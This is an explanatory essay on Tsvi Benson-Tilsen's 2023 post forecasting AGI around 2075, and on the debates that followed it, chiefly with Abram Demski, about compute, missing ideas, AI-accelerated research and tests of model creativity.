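# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post "Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk"

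## The post, its author and its forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Researchers who fear it could cause human extinction disagree about when it will arrive. The disagreement matters because a safeguard that takes thirty years to build is useless if AGI comes in five. In these debates, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the arrival date, and a "short" timeline usually puts AGI within about ten years.

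In July 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk. He is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. On 8 July he posted the same text on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum under his username, TsviBT. He put his median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 2075, and concluded that people trying to prevent catastrophe should work on projects that pay off in 20 or 50 years as well as those that pay off within 10. One such project is raising human intelligence by biological means. He has followed this advice himself, and his comments on the EA Forum include an appeal for funds for the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has that aim.

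The dates other people were giving at the time were mostly much earlier. *2023 in AI predictions*, a compilation posted on 1 January 2024, includes Siqi Chen's expectation that within three years people would either be dead or "have a god as a servant", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that everyone had gone from 30–50 years to 3–5. Many of the people who gave odds on AI outdoing the best human scientists by 2035 put them at 50% or more. Benson-Tilsen's 2075 is among the latest dates on the list, followed only by an estimate of extinction risk over a century and the economist Robin Hanson's "Centuries". The list is slanted toward short timelines and isn't a survey. Its compiler thought of long timelines as the default and so noticed the short ones, and added Hanson and Benson-Tilsen only after a commenter complained of the slant.

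In a later exchange under his post, Benson-Tilsen guessed that fifteen years earlier, people worried about existential risk would have found his dates fairly normal and most AI researchers would have found them shockingly short. The reader he was talking to remembered 2040 as a typical median in a 2010 discussion around the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). If that is right, Benson-Tilsen's dates would have been somewhat late even then.

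### What he means by AGI

Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as anything that has very large effects on the world, such as killing everyone, in the same sort of way that humanity has had enormous effects on the planet. People developed methods for working things out, used them to learn a great deal, and used what they learned to build artifacts that "move many atoms into very specific arrangements".

Benson-Tilsen's definition of AGI does not depend on exam scores, fluent conversation or employment. In a later comment he said he would be surprised if AI did not eliminate millions of jobs within ten years, and he saw no conflict between this and his forecast. His bar for AGI is high, so someone who uses "AGI" to mean a very capable assistant can reject his date without disagreeing with him about anything else.

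He also sees danger in AI that falls short of AGI. A fairly narrow program that only searched through configurations of atoms might find a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. It would not be AGI by his definition, but he counts it as an existential threat and as a possible way to an "existential win". So 2075 is not his median date for a catastrophe from AI in general.

He bases the date on what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that humanity will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples of such ideas are gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors), recombination, probability distributions, universal computation, search and world-optimization. On this view, new ideas depend largely on "great natural philosophers", and many have to come in sequence because each requires an earlier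 insight.

This view leaves open whether humanity already has all the ideas it needs. Benson-Tilsen claims that it does not, "though not super strongly", because nobody seems to him to have a design that could be known to work. A reader who thought the post had held up well after two years still could not reconcile that hedge with the forecast, and the objection has some merit. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave a 25% chance that the ideas are all there already. His forecast gives AGI at most a 10% chance of arriving in the first 10 to 15 years. Even if that whole 10% came from the case where the ideas are all there, AGI would have at most a 40% chance of arriving in that case, despite companies spending billions to use those ideas. Either he holds the claim more firmly than the hedge suggests, or he expects that combining known ideas will take a long time.

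### The numbers

He gave his probabilities reluctantly and called them "butt-numbers".

| Period | Probability of AGI | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| Next 10–15 years | 3–10% | Would be lower, but he allows for his model being wrong |
| Following 45 years or so | 40–45% | Some ideas seem to be missing, perhaps only a few; people are "distracted now" |
| Median | About 2075 | Would be later if a slump in AI funding and interest seemed likelier, but language models should already be able to make a lot of money |
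| After that | A long tail | Civilization might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard, or people might agree for a long time not to build it |

He objects to such figures partly for social reasons. People adopt one another's probabilities, so a belief spreads without new evidence (an information cascade), and they form shallow coalitions around the numbers. A bare figure also leaves out the reasoning, which is the useful part, and combines matters he has thought about with matters he has not. For instance, any date for AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research relevant to it in 15 years, which he considers largely a social question and has no idea how to answer.

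The figures are roughly consistent. The two ranges add up to 43–55% by about 2080, which fits a median in the 2070s or soon after. At the midpoints, the yearly chance rises from about 0.5% in the first period (6.5% over 12.5 years) to about 0.9% in the second (42.5% over 45 years). He later confirmed that he thought AGI likelier in 2037 than in 2027, because he expected some researchers to turn to the missing ideas once scaling up existing systems stopped producing progress. If each period's probability is spread evenly, the midpoints put the median at about 2082, and only the top of both ranges gives a median as early as about 2076. The mismatch hardly matters for numbers rounded this freely, though it suggests reading his ranges toward their upper ends.

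If he were to build a model with parts, Benson-Tilsen wrote, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for several events that happen one after another, where each has a constant chance per unit of time once the previous one has occurred. If AGI needs *k* more insights and each takes *m* years on average, the probability of having all of them within *t* years is

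P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Nobody knows *k*, hence the mixture: one distribution for each guess at *k*, with a weight for how plausible the guess is.

This illustration, whose numbers are not his, assumes that three and six missing insights are equally likely and that each insight takes 15 years on average. After 12.5 years, t/m is 0.83, and the formula gives 5.2% for three insights and 0.02% for six, so the equal mix gives about 2.6%. That is just under his 3–10%, a range he said he had raised to allow for error in his model. The mix assigns about 44% to the next 45 years, within his range of 40–45%. The median wait is about 61 years, which puts the median date at 2084, and the long tail of more than 100 years after 2023 holds about 19%.

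So a crude model of ideas arriving in sequence can produce a forecast much like his. It is no evidence for the inputs, and the output swings with them. Benson-Tilsen would go on to stretch the curve according to how many people do original AI research over time. If a larger field halved each wait to 7.5 years, the chance of AGI within 12.5 years would jump from 2.6% to 12%, and the median wait would fall to about 31 years. (He doubts that extra people can speed up sequential thinking very much.)

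### Later figures, his and other people's

LessWrong users vote each year on posts from an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published on 6 February 2025, members wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. Benson-Tilsen's post came 108th, outside the 50 that the site displays as its best of the year, while his essay "Please don't throw your mind away" came seventh. His own review of the forecast post, written that winter, began "I still basically think all of this". He added that people working on AI risk still did not understand these views, and so their portfolio of projects was out of balance.

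In an exchange under the post, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he expected enormous training runs in 2045 to have still failed to produce AGI. The exchange dates from December 2024 or later, since he mentions OpenAI's o3 model. He put the chance of AGI by 2045 at around 20%, because algorithms would have had more time to improve. This is hardly a revision, since his 2023 ranges already imply about 15% by then at their midpoints and about 20% at their tops. He was "confident but not extremely confident" that gains from more computing power would level off. He gave a 1 or 2% chance that they would not level off and would bring doom within ten years or so, with other sources of risk on top of that.

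The widest gap between two worked-out positions appears in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate that Benson-Tilsen posted in July 2025 with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher he had thanked in the 2023 post for related conversations. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski put about 50% on a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and 60% on AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen put less than 4% on the work then under way at OpenAI and similar companies leading to AGI by 2030. This figure excludes other routes to AGI, so it is not quite his total probability for that date. The odds at 60% are 36 times the odds at 4%. He told Demski that he would still dispute a forecast of 15%, but would not find it so anomalous.

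Demski acknowledged that his estimate was unsteady. Over the past few years, his median had depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. This is close to the way people's estimates influence one another that made Benson-Tilsen reluctant to publish numbers at all. Demski concentrated his probability in the years before 2030 because investment in computing clusters was growing exponentially and, he argued, could not keep doing so beyond 2030 without something quite extreme happening. If superintelligence (roughly his word for what Benson-Tilsen means by AGI) had not come by then, he expected the chance per year to plummet, at about the time when Benson-Tilsen's estimate of it rises.

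One reader went much further in an undated comment, giving about a 95% chance of AGI by 2028. The reader argued that endpoints are easier to predict than trajectories, and that whoever builds AGI may not know they are going to until they have done it. Even if both claims are true, they bear on whether AGI comes eventually and give no particular reason to expect it by 2028. Benson-Tilsen agreed to a debate, but saw little point in one if the reader would only claim to know how to build AGI and then refuse to explain how.

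In another undated comment, someone asked whether his timelines were still this long. Benson-Tilsen answered that his median was "definitely at least after 2035" and that his views had changed little. This is only a lower bound, so it does not replace 2075, though he did not repeat that figure. He also clarified that he had meant his figures to assume no pause in research and very roughly the current distribution of research labor. In 2023 he had listed a long agreement not to build AGI among the reasons for the forecast's tail. Excluding that possibility should make the forecast slightly earlier, but he had called it only a "sliver".

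Other forecasters have changed their estimates more. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened over a year, but by the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward shorter timelines. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, with a warning that these guesses were unstable. Automated AI research would not in itself count as AGI under Benson-Tilsen's definition, and he doubts that speeding up what AI companies already do would lead to AGI soon afterward.

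## General arguments about whether AGI needs new ideas

Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to come late because he thinks it needs new ideas, so much of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* responds to people who expect something else, usually computing power, to bring it sooner. Several of their arguments don't depend on what language models can do.

### Computing power as an input

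Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run consequences of AI, argued in an interview that the computing power used for machine learning was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of AI's history. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need, but the faster it grows, the more likely developers are to reach that amount in any given year.

Suppose the computing power AGI requires is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski quotes Vladimir Nesov's estimate that the computing power of a leading training system grows about 3.55-fold a year, or a little over half an order of magnitude. The chance of AGI would then be about 5.5% a year, or 1.4% if growth were a quarter as fast.

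Benson-Tilsen says the argument is valid only if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs. He thinks that great original thinkers about intelligence are one of those inputs, and that their number is rising only somewhat. Many new AI researchers think alike, and many spend their time scaling up, applying and varying existing ideas.

Demski partly agrees with Benson-Tilsen, despite expecting AGI much sooner. If nothing about AI changed before July 2030 except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold, he would give superintelligence by then at most a 10% chance. The two largely agree about computing power on its own, but disagree about how readily people will find whatever else is needed.

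Cheaper computing might help with that too. One commenter under the post had several projects that would be practical only if language models ran between 100 and a million times faster, and said the cost of running them was falling tenfold a year. At that rate the wait is two to six years. This is a good reply, because cheaper computing would make the existing thinkers more productive without requiring any more of them. Benson-Tilsen expected extra computing power to allow new experiments, some of which would raise capabilities a lot before the gains leveled off. He considered it one big jump to discover that AI could use huge amounts of data and computing power, and saw no good evidence that this led to improvement without limit. But his prediction about what the experiments will find is no reason to think they couldn't do some of the work he assigns to great thinkers.

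### Evolving an AGI

Shulman also argues that with enough computing power, people could eventually run an artificial evolution big enough to find AGI. Ajeya Cotra's report on the computing power needed for AGI contains the same idea.

Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts this but doesn't expect it soon. He thinks that in early attempts, life would never get started, or the simulated creatures would never get far beyond the abilities programmers had built in. The programmers could simulate physics in finer detail, or search through many settings for a more promising world, but either would take more computing power. Shortcuts would save some computing power but might cut off a dimension along which evolution needed to search, and progress would then gradually stop. Natural evolution also took a very long time, and he thinks speeding it up would require significant new ideas.

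In the 2025 debate, he added that evolution can favor a genetic change whose benefit appears only after 20 years of life as easily as one that improves a half-second reaction. By contrast, he said, AI developers put most of their optimization into short, single tasks. They also test ideas in small training runs before paying for large ones, so they mostly learn about problems that show up in small runs. Demski agreed with all of this.

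A commenter under the 2023 post drew a lesson from evolution that is more encouraging for AGI developers. The commenter argued that evolution, a blind process, fit general intelligence into a 10-watt brain of about 1,000 cubic centimeters. Since evolution got past every hard, independent obstacle, there can be only so many, and human designers are free of many of its constraints. Evolution also did no philosophy, and people often get smarter without doing any, so explicit insight into intelligence might be one of several ways forward.

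Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was inefficient, and he expects humans to make AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. But he objected to the commenter's phrase "brute force", because evolution draws on design ideas stored in genomes and ecosystems and searches in many directions at once.

This concession hardly constrains the date, though it sounds big. A millionth of the roughly 600 million years since the first animals is 600 years, while a millionth of the six or seven million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated is six or seven years. One reader of the debate favored something like the later starting point, arguing that chimpanzees already had basically all the necessary brain design and the rest was a matter of scale. Evolution shows that AGI is possible, and perhaps that nobody has to understand it first. But estimating a date from evolution requires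 knowing how far along evolution's path current AI has come.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen often meets people who think that researchers have removed certain obstacles that stood between AI and AGI, and that AGI could now arrive at any time. He answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is blocking it from doing so; someone has to engineer it. He accepts that people can build a system that performs a task without understanding much of how it works, as they constantly do in machine learning. But most computer code doesn't improve itself indefinitely, and he thinks that making code that does will take real science.

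Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, pointed out that things that grow are different, since animal breeders get results while knowing almost nothing about what goes on inside the animal. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among genes that evolution has already optimized, while AI researchers have no comparable stock of mental content. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were recombining and mutating detailed computer copies of human brains.

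AI researchers can draw on most of what people have written down. A reader raised this in a later exchange under the post, after Benson-Tilsen had asked how long it would take to make a minimal self-replicating organism from scratch, without copying DNA from existing life. The reader answered that AI developers are not working from scratch, because they have training data, and that learning systems have already produced structure out of proportion to what their builders understood. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the analogy fails here. He still thought the data reveal little about how minds work, and compared the task to working out how a metal-casting machine works inside from movements in commodity prices. The reader saw no firm minimum for how much learning methods still had to improve, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that nobody knows.

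Another version of the no-blockers intuition is the market argument that so many people are trying to make AGI that one of them will succeed unless some strong obstacle stops them all. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is "kind of true", but he objects when people use it to show that the necessary understanding already exists. He calls this an accounting mistake, because they are relying on somebody else to supply the missing idea and so can't conclude that no idea is missing.

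The best answer to the bridge comparison came from a commenter who argued, without claiming to see a route to AGI, that experts can find a simple, revealing experiment by intuition when they have new parts to play with. Recent AI research had produced many new parts, some by blind experiment, and the commenter thought people hadn't tinkered with them long enough to rule out big advances. The commenter said one's estimate should fall if scaling stops producing new capabilities or becomes unaffordable, or if a year or two passes without a significant breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure that they disagreed, since he had left some probability for AGI within 10 to 15 years. The commenter's standard is fair, and progress up to late 2026 gives no reason to lower the estimate under it.

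Some people say "we just need X" to reach AGI, where X is a particular missing part. Benson-Tilsen's examples include memory, continual learning, AIs that do AI research, and self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. Self-play can generate endless data of rising difficulty, and it produced AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion program for chess, shogi and Go. Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers already have most of the power of self-play, because a working example of some kind of thing is usually not the most powerful example of it, and the self-play of evolution and of human children has far more structure than a game against one's own copy.

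He was harsher with Noosphere89, a commenter who argued that continual learning and long-term memory were nearly the only bottlenecks. Noosphere89 reasoned that people can build a large insight out of small ones because their brains keep changing as they work, while a language model forgets the small ones. Benson-Tilsen complained that this assumed, for no reason, that adding the missing abilities to a program would make it an AGI. Another reader objected that Noosphere89 had given an argument, and that seems right. An explanation of why one defect would cause many different failures is some evidence that fixing it would help a lot, but much weaker evidence that nothing else is missing.

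### The bitter lesson

In his essay on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that AI researchers who built human knowledge of a subject into their programs kept losing to researchers who used general methods, such as search and learning, that improve with more computing power. Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody has to invent these general methods, so Sutton's observation doesn't support some people's conclusion that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. He reads the lesson as moving the difficulty from details, such as how to detect edges in a picture, to abstract matters, such as how learning and feedback should fit together.

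He is surely right about the logic. But AI companies do invent general methods, and Demski emphasized their record of doing so. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained on human judgments of its answers as well as on plain text prediction. "Reasoning" models followed in September 2024. Developers trained them to work through problems at length by rewarding answers that a computer could check. Each change let models improve beyond the limits of the previous method. Demski also thought the choice of method had historically mattered less than doing it well. In his view, genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning when people put similar amounts of ingenuity and computing power into each.

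Benson-Tilsen compared this to a carriage whose team of horses has doubled from one to two to four to eight. He argued that it would be a mistake to forecast a horse-drawn carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented other ways to drive them. Demski broadly accepted the comparison but rejected the conclusion Benson-Tilsen drew from it about AI. They disagree about whether changes like those of 2022 and 2024 are new methods, like new kinds of engine, or more of the same, like extra horses.

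### The argument in five steps

In the same debate, Benson-Tilsen tried to get Demski to say exactly where they parted, and restated his own view roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A given piece of silicon does not contain those ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges. So, before looking at the evidence, general intelligence is probably a rather long way off.
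3. There is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So a forecaster should be fairly uninformed about the date, though the evidence points somewhat toward an earlier one.
5. An uninformed forecast is spread out over time, which means a long timeline.

Demski agreed that AGI needs ideas, though he expected them to be easier to find. He also agreed about silicon, but denied that this puts AGI far off, since the same reasoning would imply that bridges are far off in a world full of engineers trying to build them. His objection is sound, because we can't infer how long people will take to build something from the fact that it doesn't arise by itself. In his closing remarks, Benson-Tilsen accepted that people trying to build a bridge make one much more likely, and more likely to come soon. He then put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts success within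 a few years, arguing that they should have seen a proof of concept for the core elements. He had not seen one for AGI.

He can do without the faulty inference, since the third, fourth and fifth steps don't need it. They have a weakness of their own, however. How late an "uninformed" forecast comes out depends on what the forecaster counts. A standard way to forecast from ignorance is Laplace's rule of succession: after N failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next n tries is

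n / (n + N + 1)

Suppose each year since 1956, when AI became a named field of research, counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, making 67 failures by 2023. Laplace's rule of succession then gives AGI a 13–18% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2091. A forecaster with no other information could therefore reach a median as late as Benson-Tilsen's, but would give early AGI a higher chance than his 3–10%. His lower figure needs positive reasons to believe that ideas are missing, not just a lack of evidence that people have them.

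The result changes greatly if the forecaster counts effort instead of years. If the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every ten years, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting computing power, which grows 3.55 times a year, gives about 72% within a single year. The same calculation would have given 72% in every earlier year of equally fast growth, and AGI did not come. A forecaster can't choose between these measures from ignorance alone. The choice requires a view about which input is scarce, so the five steps lead back to the argument with Shulman.

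Demski responded to the point about the lack of evidence for the ideas by saying that he could talk to his computer as he would to a human. He granted that the strength of this reply depends on how much intelligence a language model needs to talk this way.

Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. He argued that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that the comparison suits AI safety, where the first missed problem may kill everyone, whereas capabilities researchers can try again when an attempt fails.

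Bagiński replied that endless retries only show that AGI will come eventually, whereas the claim under debate was a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. He also suspected that many of the failures might share a cause that would remain after each one was fixed. Demski thought that every fix would improve the researchers' own tools, so they might succeed before anyone found the shared cause. Bagiński's argument is stronger on timing, unless the tools greatly improve the research. By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

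### Whether AI can speed up the search

Benson-Tilsen's reason for doubting a great speed-up is a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a program that spends 50% of its time on task A and 25% each on B and C. If a programmer cuts A from 50% to 1% of the original running time, the whole program takes 51% as long and runs 1.96 times as fast. Cutting A again, to 0.1%, raises this only to just under 2. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

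1 / (1 − p + p/s)

and no value of s can lift it above 1 / (1 − p). He therefore asks whether AI helps with every part of AI research, by an amount that keeps growing, and in particular whether it helps people come up with really new ideas.

In the 2025 debate he agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads toward AGI, but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the pace. The ideas he has in mind require deep context and long struggle. Most people never have such an idea, and ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many. He also believed that OpenAI and similar companies were working on something else, so tripling their speed would hardly matter.

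Even a twofold speed-up would matter to his forecast, though. His median of 2075 is about 49 years away from late 2026. If the relevant research ran twice as fast from now on, the median would move to around 2051, unless he had already allowed for such a speed-up.

Demski thinks building things takes up a much larger share of the work. A professor may have a design for a thinking machine that takes 30 years and several generations of graduate students to implement. If AI cuts the 30 years to a few weeks, researchers can try every neglected idea and learn quickly which ones fail. If the design itself took three years, to pick a figure for illustration, the whole project would go about 11 times faster. Both men accept this way of calculating the speedup but disagree about how much of the work is building. Demski thinks AI could also combine the insights scattered across published papers into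 one system, with humans still supplying the judgment.

Some evidence about those shares comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. Commenters on his note discussed the case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. On the same assumption, an eightfold rise means the other work took at most an eighth of the time. The more likely explanation is that people write more code of less value when writing it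 takes less effort. One commenter said that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at results instead of code. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

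Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against a ceiling near a twofold speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff also thought that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

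In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a different account, saying it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

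Neither company's experience settles Benson-Tilsen's claim, because both sets of figures are about how fast a company is progressing at what it already does, and he had said in the debate that he was claiming almost nothing about that. Benchmark scores can rise faster because staff write code faster, run more experiments or have better ideas, and the scores don't show which. Steady progress at DeepMind would not prove him right either, since a shortage of chips or of people to check the work could hold a company back, just as a shortage of ideas could.

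The time between major changes in training methods would be a more direct measure. Demski counted about one change every two years and expected them to become more frequent with AI's help. If they started happening every few months, Benson-Tilsen would have to explain why none of them was the kind of idea he meant.

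## What language models can do, and the tests readers asked for

Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about how many of the ideas behind AGI have already been found, and the main evidence is how language models behave. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen called the language models of 2023 scary and said they should lead people to expect AGI somewhat sooner. But he thought many people drew far too much from them.

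### What he thought the models lacked

He claimed that a language model has fixed, partial concepts. Within limits, it can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but they don't grow or change to fit a new situation as a person's concepts do. So a trained model will fail to recognize or use some new analogies that people could handle easily. He also thought the concepts were mostly "in the data". More training adds concepts, but the model needs far more examples than a person would. He didn't expect continual training to fix this if it resembled existing training.

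One reader asked how Benson-Tilsen knew this, since you can teach a model a new game in one session and it will play by the rules. That example counts against the word "fixed", but the model may only need to combine concepts it already has to learn a game from its rules.

Benson-Tilsen's other main claim is that you can't infer understanding from a language model's fluent language as you can from a person's. If a person says certain things about category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), you can infer that they have a feel for the objects involved and could spot the same structure elsewhere, or work out what changes when you remove a property. He thinks this inference fails for language models because developers optimize them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples, while many signs of real understanding are slow to appear and hard to score.

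In the 2025 debate he named what he thought was missing. People have an idea "originarily" when they arrive at it by their own route instead of copying it, even if others had it first. Children, for example, mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and then attach the word "chair" to it.

One reader replied that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that models already had basically all the tools of a moderately smart person. Benson-Tilsen said this made him feel like the subject of an Asch conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the room insists that the short line is the long one. Another reader thought a machine could become superhuman just by using existing concepts well. Benson-Tilsen answered that he watches for concept formation because it would be a sign that a system has the properties that make it dangerous, and that he wasn't calling the lack of new concepts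 an obstacle. A model that fails his tests could therefore still be dangerous.

### The missing update

When a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen says they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conclusions are competing explanations of a success. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has general intelligence and, independently, an 80% chance that a task requires it. Assume also that a system with general intelligence will succeed, and that a system without it will succeed only if the task doesn't require it. The chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the system succeeds, the chance that it has general intelligence rises from 10%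 to 36% (0.1/0.28), and the chance that the task requires it falls from 80% to 29% (0.08/0.28).

So he is right that both beliefs should move. But if you had been 99% sure that the task required general intelligence, you should now be 92% sure that the system has it. Your earlier beliefs determine how much of the surprise you can attribute to the task being easy, which is a good reason to write predictions down.

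Several surprises should also be stronger evidence than one. In the same example, success at a second, unrelated task would raise the 36% to 74%. This doesn't hold if the successes have a common cause, as Benson-Tilsen thinks they do. Demski had compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that a gate further upstream had just opened fully, meaning that developers had learned to distill huge amounts of human writing into a program. On this view, recent progress is weak evidence of how far AI will advance.

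In his later review of the post, Benson-Tilsen said he would now add a comparison with search engines. They were a huge jump in what computers could do, and someone who ignored how they worked might marvel that a few keystrokes now produced poetry as good as Billy Collins's. He was warning against forecasting from a category as vague as "has capabilities". The warning is fair, but a search engine can only find a poem that somebody has already written, so the comparison does less to explain how a language model could produce a proof that nobody had written.

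### Demski's replies

Demski largely accepted the missing update. He had expected models that converse this well to understand much more than they do. But he doubted that their weaknesses were fundamental, mainly because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. Entrants matched the language skills of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by changing the design somewhat and going over the same data more times.

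Benson-Tilsen asked, "So it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski answered that he used to think models of this kind had to memorize many cases where a person would use one generalization, which should have made even GPT-2's level impossible. He thought the same methods might reach GPT-4's level with bigger budgets. BabyLM is good evidence against a strict limit on learning grammar and everyday language from little data, but weaker evidence about learning mathematics or science that way.

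Demski also cited the "connecting the dots" paper, in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write out the function's code, which appeared nowhere in the training data. Demski saw a little creativity in this. Benson-Tilsen said the models had only attached a label to mental elements they already had, whereas a child has to form the concept of a chair before naming it. He seems right about this example, since a model that can write code has already learned what functions do.

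But Demski worried that this was "god-of-the-gaps arguing", in which creativity means whatever AI can't do yet. He noted that it's easy to call an innovation obvious afterward, because nobody has a clear standard for what counts as an innovation.

Benson-Tilsen and Demski came closest to the root of their disagreement when they discussed where a model could learn to think creatively. Benson-Tilsen thought training data reveal little about how minds work because mathematicians, with a few exceptions such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, publish their results and leave out the false starts. Demski replied that models also learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answers, so they are limited by what people can test rather than by what people have written down. The results of 2026 favor Demski here. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of data up to August 2026,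 suggests this kind of training as one possible reason why models went from almost no notable discoveries in early 2025 to many a year later.

### The tests

Readers kept asking Benson-Tilsen what would change his mind, which frustrated him. He said people constantly rely on judgments they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant acted on purpose or whether an idea is interesting. To satisfy his critics, he had to name something that a general intelligence could do and that they would be forced to recognize. It also couldn't turn out to be in the training data or easy to do without creativity. If he guessed wrong, they would accuse him of moving the goalposts.

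Benson-Tilsen has a point, since a poor test can miss a real difference. But readers still have to judge the forecast, and a forecaster who never says what would count against it can explain away any result. To his credit, he did name some tests.

| Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians | Not met, though there is at least one good candidate |
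| A model does insightful science on its own | Undecidable as worded; arguably met in parts of mathematics |
| A model matches current ones with 300 times less training data | Apparently not met |
| A model that has never read about angular momentum learns to reason about it from examples | Apparently untried, and he has withdrawn it |
| A reader's test: within three years of July 2023, a field widely adopts a new, useful concept from a model | Probably not met |
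| A reader's test: a system solves over 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, starting from bare axioms and no human mathematics | Apparently untried |

He said language models probably wouldn't do the first three "in the next few years", and repeated this in July 2025, so that period hasn't ended yet.

Benson-Tilsen proposed the angular-momentum test in 2023 as an example of a concept that would be really new to a model. Developers would remove everything related to angular momentum from the training text, but leave in momentum and rotation. Another reader later predicted that a reasoning model would notice the right quantity if it saw several problems where it was useful. Benson-Tilsen said this wouldn't surprise him very much, and that his example was "very underspecified/confused". Ideas have long histories and can't be cleanly separated from one another. Physicists had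 worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote it as a cross product (a way of multiplying two vectors), so it was unclear whether the developers should delete cross products too.

He liked the Olympiad test better, and said a pass would be "really crazy to see". He was much less sure about a version that required solving only 25% of the problems. The models behind the 2026 results were trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so those results don't settle whether a model could pass this test.

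### Proofs

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen said he would be "pretty impressed" by a model that could tell valid proofs from invalid ones in reasonable generality. As late as 2025, Demski found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible argument with a basic error, often assuming what it had to prove. Newer versions still made such errors, but they were harder to spot.

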